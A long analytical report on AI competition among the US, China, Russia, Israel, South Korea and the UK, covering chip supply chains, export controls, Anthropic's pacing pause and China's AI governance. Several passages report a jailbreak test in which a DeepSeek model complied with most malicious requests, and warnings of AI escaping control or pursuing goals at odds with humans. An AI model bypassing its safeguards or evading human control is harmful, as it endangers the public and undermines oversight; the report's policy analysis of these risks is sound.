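# AI competition among the United States, China, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the prospects for agreement between rivals

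## What the six states are competing for

The six states are competing to build, own and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for economic growth and military power. The competition took shape in the mid-2010s and intensified after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and general-purpose AI reached the public. The United States and China lead by a wide margin. Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom are much smaller competitors, though each matters for a different reason.

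Most AI today uses machine learning, in which developers train a model instead of writing out the rules it follows. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output fits a vast body of examples. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. The computing capacity available for this work is called compute, and much of the competition is over who has it. Compute depends on a physical supply chain that no single government controls.

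### The chain from chip design to applications

The chain begins with the design of AI chips, the processors built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. American companies dominate this step, with 85% of the market for chip designs and design software to China's 5%, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. The largest is Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. The world total at the end of 2025 equalled about 17.1 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute. China's main designer is Huawei. Estimates gathered in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, put Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

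Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns with light, layer upon layer, onto silicon wafers. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, which fit more computing power into the same area. The finest lines require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies EUV machines. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of €32.7 billion and an EUV model that handles 230 wafers an hour, against 160 for its predecessor. Makers of both processors and advanced memory buy EUV machines. Export rules keep these machines out of China, but Chinese factories buy many of ASML's older models. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, by number, went to China, down from 41% the year before. Only 12% went to the United States, because most of the factories that make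 American companies' chips are in Asia.

Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing. Nvidia and most other designers own no factories and hire a contract manufacturer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's largest contract manufacturer, SMIC, had 5.4%. These shares cover contract chips of every kind, including simple ones, so SMIC could have nearly the same revenue as Samsung without being able to make the same chips. Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes virtually all leading AI chips, though the company's US expansion began operating in 2025.

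A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips on top of one another to move more data at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring connects them. This memory is South Korea's great asset. SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's revenue from it in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

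Memory has also become the scarcest and most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about half of component costs at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025, and all three suppliers have in effect sold out. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won ($75 billion), more than four times the figure a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80% (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted...*). China has a memory maker, CXMT, whose share of the whole market for DRAM, the kind of memory used in the stacks, fell from 10% to 9% in the same quarter, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, 2026, *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%*). Epoch AI calculates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

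Finished chips go into data centres, buildings that hold thousands of them together with power and cooling. Stanford HAI reports that the United States had 5,427 data centres of all kinds in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. The United Kingdom had 523, China 449 and Russia 251. Counting buildings is a crude measure because they differ so much in size. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Tracking where the chips end up is more informative. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025.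 That figure includes chips they own in other countries but leaves out smuggled ones.

Companies train models in the data centres. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, so neither its maker nor its home government can control it once it is released. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one from the United Kingdom. Israel and Russia do not appear on its chart. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. The count relies on a hand-picked list and measures neither quality nor use. The British figure probably understates the country's role, since Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. How far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones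 is much disputed.

The last step is applications, such as chatbots, programming tools, drug research, and software that steers a car or a drone. No country dominates this step. A company or an army can build on someone else's model for a small fraction of what the model cost to train, so small states have more room to compete here than at earlier steps. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

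Even the United States depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply, according to Epoch AI, which traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others.

### Why the technology is both civilian and military

Governments would care about this chain for its economic value alone, but they care more because its products have both civilian and military uses. A program that finds tumours in medical scans uses the same methods and chips as one that finds vehicles in drone video, and the two differ mainly in their training images. A language model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages. Nearly all the expense is in making the first copy, so an army can adopt a company's commercial product at little cost.

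Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but they differ physically. A bomb needs uranium far more enriched than the fuel of an ordinary power station, and inspectors can measure the enrichment. They have no comparable test for a data centre. One that serves a bank looks the same from outside, and largely the same from inside, as one that serves an air force. This makes it hard to sell chips to a rival's companies without also supplying its army, and hard to draft an arms control treaty.

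Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, so armed forces have to buy from them or work with them. China's leaders have made this a policy, called military-civil fusion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found in 2021 that most suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military were private technology companies founded after 2010. American companies have also moved toward military work, but more hesitantly. OpenAI's terms included a blanket ban on military use until January 2024.

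Military AI includes several different kinds of system. One is the decision-support system, software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person who decides. It might compare satellite pictures, phone records and reports from the field, and give an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. The officer makes the decision, at least formally. How much control this gives the officer depends on how long he or she has to check each proposal, and on whether he or she can find out why the software made it.

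An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This excludes a drone that a pilot steers by radio, however advanced its camera. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, arguably qualifies because it circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The Harpy uses little that anybody would now call AI. AI adds the ability to recognise targets that emit no signal, such as a truck or a person. States have never agreed on a definition of these weapons, or on how much human control over them is enough.

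Cyber operations are intrusions into computers and networks to spy, steal or disrupt. AI can search software for flaws and write the code that exploits them. Defenders also need to find flaws so they can repair them, so a model that is good at protecting a power grid will tend to be good at attacking one.

People often confuse these uses by calling them all "killer robots", but a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover all of them. It would not apply to decision-support systems, even where an officer approves a target every few seconds, or to attacks that consist only of code.

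### How governments came to see AI as strategic

Armed forces have paid for AI research since the 1960s. In American policy, the idea that AI might decide the balance of power between states dates from November 2014, when the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched what became the Third Offset strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. In the 1950s the United States used nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it used precision weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, so Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, looked for the next advantage in robotics, autonomous systems and AI.

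In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul, years earlier than most experts had expected. The South Korean government responded within days by promising about 1 trillion won for AI research over five years.

Events in 2017 then established the idea of an AI race. In April, Work set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, which the American military was collecting faster than its analysts could watch it. Google took on part of the project, thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. In July 2017 China's government, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by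 2030, with a core AI industry worth about $150 billion.

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "ruler of the world". Speakers on the AI race have regularly quoted that line since, but they usually omit his further comments that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. Russia was in no position to lead then and is not now, so the remark is better evidence of how leaders had begun to talk about AI than of what Russia could do.

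Governments followed this talk with new institutions and policies. The Pentagon opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and Russia and South Korea adopted national AI strategies in 2019. In March 2021 a commission created by the US Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt concluded that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. In May 2021 Israeli officers described that month's fighting in Gaza as the first "AI war". The United Kingdom adopted a national AI strategy in September 2021, and the United States imposed its first export controls on AI chips in October 2022.

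### Two leaders and four others

The United States and China lead on most measures of AI competition, and on some measures one of them is far ahead of every other country. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times as much as into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. This comparison overstates the American lead because it omits state money. By one estimate, Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. China also leads in research papers, citations and patents granted. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number who move there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

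The other four states are included for their roles in war, diplomacy and the AI production chain rather than for their size. On production alone, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have a better claim than Russia or Israel. But Russia and Israel have used AI in combat, so their practice shapes what other armies consider normal. Russia and the United Kingdom hold vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. South Korea makes the memory chips that both the United States and China want, and it borders a nuclear-armed enemy. The four also show how much choice the rivalry leaves to other countries, since Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom are American partners with interests of their own, and Russia has grown dependent on China.

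| State | Leading firms | Special strength | Main dependence | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Chip design, compute, frontier models | Taiwanese fabrication, South Korean memory | $285.9bn |
| China | Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Research output, open-weight models, manufacturing | Foreign memory, AI chips and lithography machines | $12.4bn, without state funds |
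| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American-owned), Arm (Japanese-owned) | Research, safety testing of frontier models | American chips, cloud services and capital | $5.9bn |
| Israel | Elbit Systems, Rafael, Check Point | Military AI, cybersecurity | American chips, cloud services and military aid | $3.6bn |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung, LG, Naver | High-bandwidth memory | American chip designers, Dutch lithography machines | $1.8bn |
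| Russia | Sberbank, Yandex | Wartime experience with drones | Imported chips, often by way of China | Outside the top 15 |

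## The view that the United States should stay ahead

The last three American administrations have tried to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* describes as a strategy for keeping American dominance. In the White House announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". The fullest arguments for staying ahead come from outside government, chiefly from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

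Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made an early version of the case in June 2024 in a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". According to Kannegieter (2024), he expected that AI could match people at complex knowledge work as soon as 2027, and thought the survival of the free world was at stake. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes his argument that such AI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later, giving whoever had them a decisive military advantage. If that was China, the result might be a totalitarian world regime that nobody could remove. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For instance, export controls have been looser than he expected.

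### The argument from a lead

Amodei also begins with the power AI could give a country. He expects companies to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A government could assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to weapons research and ten million to intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

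Such a lead might also last. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that there would be two AI powers if China could get the chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while. Because AI helps to build better AI, that temporary lead could become durable.

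In April 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

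This view assumes that better models quickly turn into military strength. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new capability within weeks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this link more than he demonstrates it, and asks why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should suddenly count for so little. Amodei's own reasoning lends the objection some support. He thinks China could pull ahead if the two countries had equally good AI, partly because of its industrial base. An American lead in models would therefore have to be big enough to outweigh China's industrial advantage. The three-year gap in Amodei's comparison is at least three times the lead he thinks the United States usually has.

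Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much repression they can carry out. AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to China's sale of such tools to other autocrats. Amodei wants to deny China military dominance, but not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

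This argument depends on democracies behaving better, which Amodei does not take for granted. He wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop its agencies from analysing personal data bought in bulk from private companies.

A lead is also supposed to give a country time to work on safety. If two rivals are level, each has reason to release models before testing them properly, and their governments have reason not to regulate. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that a country two years ahead could "maybe" spend six months of that making its systems safe. He said a country can get ahead by speeding up, which leaves it less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back, which leaves it more. This is why someone who worries about AI risk can also firmly support export controls.

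The argument is stronger if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, and Anthropic cites some evidence that they are. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. However, these figures concern misuse by users and provide little evidence about whether either country's developers could keep control of a much more capable system.

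Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more immediate reason on 20 November 2026. He said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This argument holds only if defenders get the better model and fix the flaws it finds before attackers find them with a weaker one, but it doesn't depend on any forecast about superhuman AI.

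Finally, supporters expect a lead to give the United States bargaining power. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, defend one another, and keep everyone else out of the supply chain. Other countries could join if they met its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and staying out would become steadily less attractive. Anthropic believes that tighter export controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that Beijing would be most willing to cooperate on safety when facing a lead that large.

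Events in 2026 only partly fit that prediction. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that, as he understood it, Beijing had shown little interest in talks on AI safety. By November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and were setting up a regular dialogue. The American lead was then far less than two years. Beijing was therefore willing to talk without a larger American lead, though one may still be necessary for an agreement that requires concessions from Beijing.

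### Whether to sell China chips

People who want the United States to lead disagree over whether to sell advanced chips to China. Amodei opposes selling it any. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime leader, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI when the Action Plan came out, would sell it some because they want the world, including China, to keep depending on American technology. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia would sell the chips.

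The Action Plan has something for each camp. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan promotes "full-stack" exports, in which American companies sell chips, models and applications as a package, and also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls against adversaries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research group, saw the Trump administration's active promotion of American AI abroad as the real change, since the Biden administration had relied mainly on restriction.

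Almost nobody in this debate objects to selling AI to friendly countries, and Anthropic supports it too. Amodei's complaint is about treating AI as an ordinary export, like telecommunications equipment, when he thinks it will matter at least as much as nuclear weapons. His case for denying China chips depends on four claims:

- Chips, more than talent or ideas, limit what Chinese laboratories can do.
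- China cannot make enough of its own. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output, already small beside Nvidia's, drops to 2% of it in 2027.
- China cannot get enough of them by other routes.
- The decisive period comes soon. Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he expects the contest to be settled by 2030 at the latest.

The claim about other routes looks weakest. In January 2025 Amodei reasoned that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion. In a paper 16 months later, Anthropic cited a single criminal case involving $2.5 billion worth of servers. It added that Chinese companies were renting banned chips in South-East Asia and training models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic takes this as a reason to close the gaps, but it is also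 evidence that a policy of denial has to keep expanding to work.

Those who favour selling chips to China point out that chips come with software, so programmers who have written their code for Nvidia's chips find it hard to move to Huawei's. They argue that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, its customers there will go to Huawei, which will gain both the money and the users it needs to improve. If the United States instead allows sales of chips a generation or so behind the best, it keeps its lead, earns the revenue and can threaten to cut off supplies. Huang made part of this case directly to Trump, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help to push back Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

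This reasoning holds only if China wants the chips and, once it has them, becomes less interested in building its own chip industry. The evidence on both points is poor. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build up their own suppliers. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who thought American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference but would not slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling the chips would help China without making it more dependent on the United States. Beijing's big chip programmes also began years before the export controls.

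The threat to cut off supplies also has a weakness, because a seller can withhold only future shipments. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that an American cloud company can instantly end a customer's access to rented chips, whereas a customer who owns the chips can keep training new models. Anthropic also uses the dependence argument against selling chips to China, arguing that if Chinese companies fill their data centres at home with American chips, Huawei can export its own and win over the countries that Washington hopes to supply.

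Much of the disagreement is about when AI will become decisive. If that happens by 2030, a stronger Huawei in 2038 is a minor drawback. If it takes decades, the United States may have given up a valuable market and pushed China into building a complete industry of its own.

The administration has not settled the matter, and its current policy falls between the two camps. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"* reported that Lutnick had suggested stronger controls at his confirmation hearing in January 2025. In November 2026 Lutnick's Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries, but said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that Commerce had resisted "to the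 bitter end". Sales of the H200 remain legal under licence.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it. The best test so far came on 30 November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No accident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to work such as alignment.

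Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, Anthropic's six-week pause gave up between 12% and 23% of the American lead, not far from the quarter he had suggested to ChinaTalk.

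The delay had little effect on AI progress because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure is slightly higher.

Another of Anthropic's commitments may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over that research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond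 human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. All these estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the paper's results do not confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate.

Better security and the work of 100 more people on alignment are useful even if they delay the next model by only the estimated two to three days. Anthropic gave up something for safety without an accident forcing it to, which a cynic would not have predicted. But it gave up little, and it was a company with an unusual commitment to safety, acting on its own.

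Anthropic was also using up its own lead over other companies, not the national lead that the argument concerns. Its closest competitors are American, so even if the United States were two years ahead of China, a long pause would cause Anthropic to lose ground to OpenAI and Google well before the country lost ground to China. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all the American companies, while nothing can bind both the United States and China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would prevent such an agreement. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, had warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

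Whether the United States uses its lead to take precautions therefore depends largely on its government, and the signs are mixed at best. When Trump agreed to the incident warnings in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took the same position. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to tighten the chip controls.

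Even a government willing to use its whole lead to reduce the risks of AI might find the lead too short. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

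## How China and Russia see the competition

In official texts, China's leaders describe AI as a public good that every country has a right to develop, and say the United States is withholding the means to do so. They rarely describe it as a race for one country to win. Russia makes a similar complaint from a much weaker position, since it has few advanced chips and builds its AI partly on Chinese models, but it has more influence over the rules for weapons.

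### China's case against the controls

Beijing regards American export controls as an attempt to stop China from growing stronger. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, traces this effort to the first Trump administration. That administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. The Biden administration then promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright. Beijing believes the restrictions keep expanding. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that when Washington extended the controls to rented chips in November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce accused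 it of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

Amodei's argument partly supports this reading. He would let China have the medical benefits of AI, but withholding chips holds back Chinese hospitals as well as the Chinese army. Americans can answer that, because of China's military-civil fusion, they cannot supply the hospitals without also supplying the army.

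China argues in its diplomacy that AI should be governed through the United Nations. In October 2023 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a *Global AI Governance Initiative*, under which all countries, whatever their size or social system, would have equal rights to develop and use AI. Beijing opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, and it supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) expanded this into 13 points, including making the UN the "main channel", removing barriers to technology, and having governments share information about AI risks.

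In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. At the same conference as Xi, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

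The UN suits China for practical reasons too. Developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and China has a veto in the Security Council, whereas the G7 and other Western-led groups exclude it. China's texts also insist on national sovereignty, which in practice lets each government monitor and censor at home as it likes. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Open-weight models serve the same purpose. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng sees them as a way to win over foreign developers and poorer countries, much as Mao's armies took the countryside before the cities.

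### Whether cooperation is a way around the controls

Critics in Washington suspect that Beijing calls for cooperation in order to loosen US export controls, and the timing and wording of its proposals support that suspicion. Xi announced the 2023 initiative a day after the United States tightened its chip rules. Beijing's documents combine safety proposals with a demand to remove technology barriers, so a government that accepted them in full would find it hard to keep its export controls. MLex's *China white paper stresses AI cooperation, trade in global governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Beijing again linked AI governance to supply chains and access to technology. The Trump administration also objects, in its AI Action Plan, that Chinese companies have tried to use international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

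Chinese officials reply that it is Washington that has mixed security with trade. Xi urged other countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. In this view, countries that make safety rules while denying others the technology are protecting their own lead, and the countries they shut out have little reason to follow those rules.

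Washington issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Beijing therefore did not make looser controls a condition of talking, though it could still demand chips in return for any binding agreement.

The other event weakens China's position. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China restricts its own best technology for security reasons, it can no longer easily argue that such restrictions are wrong in principle.

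### Self-reliance and widespread use

At home, Beijing is responding to the controls by trying to rely less on the United States. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports that the plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve this. The plan's priorities include high-performance chips, computing infrastructure and basic software, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). These are meant to support the larger aim of using AI across the economy.

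The main policy for doing so is "AI Plus", which China's State Council set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include cars, phones, computers and watches, so ordinary sales of new products could meet much of the target. The policy also encourages universities to give students credit for work on open-source software, and promotes AI in policing and early warning of threats to public security. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the aim as widespread use that officials can monitor and steer.

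By official figures, the programme has started well. According to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025. This already exceeded the 2017 development plan's target for 2030. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations reported using generative AI, against 65% of American ones, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that other surveys contradict this.

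### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Many Americans argue that the United States cannot slow down AI development because China will not. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists whether that assumption is right and got mixed answers.

The Chinese government's documents suggest that its main aim is widespread use of AI. The new Five-Year Plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but calls only for "exploring pathways" toward it. The plan also supports specialised models alongside general ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge each advance by whether it brings AGI closer. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would bring the decisive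 military advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted. He said specialists in nuclear security find it hard to believe that superintelligence could disable another country's arsenal.

Company leaders are more ambitious. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading laboratory, has the same goal. He added that other Chinese companies talk on their earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

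These findings are compatible, because a company can pursue AGI while the government concentrates on factories and hospitals. Neither group has as much compute as its American rivals. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* concludes that China is not close to automating AI research. Zilan Qian, who wrote it, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden explosion driven by software. She suspects that people in each country expect the route their country is best equipped to take, since the United States has the chips and China has the factories.

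If Qian is right, China's present strategy is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips, because a government short of compute would emphasise practical uses whether or not it wanted superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' direction to both industry constraints and official policy.

Chorzempa thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that leave the hardest alignment and security problems to the Americans and expect to build on the results. If so, an American slowdown would slow them too, at least until they caught up, and American safety research could make Chinese models safer, provided American companies published it.

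### China's work on frontier safety

Chinese officials now write openly about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was the first time he had mentioned that risk in connection with AI. In September China issued a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers both loss of control and malicious use, as Nicolas Miailhe of the association AI Safety Connect points out in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026).

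In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan knows of no stronger language on the subject in a Chinese publication this authoritative. But some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing AI development.

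Such statements are hard to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against attack, and Arcesati notes that "control" can refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. The Five-Year Plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as risks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and began to take it up as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is sincere or a bid for influence abroad.

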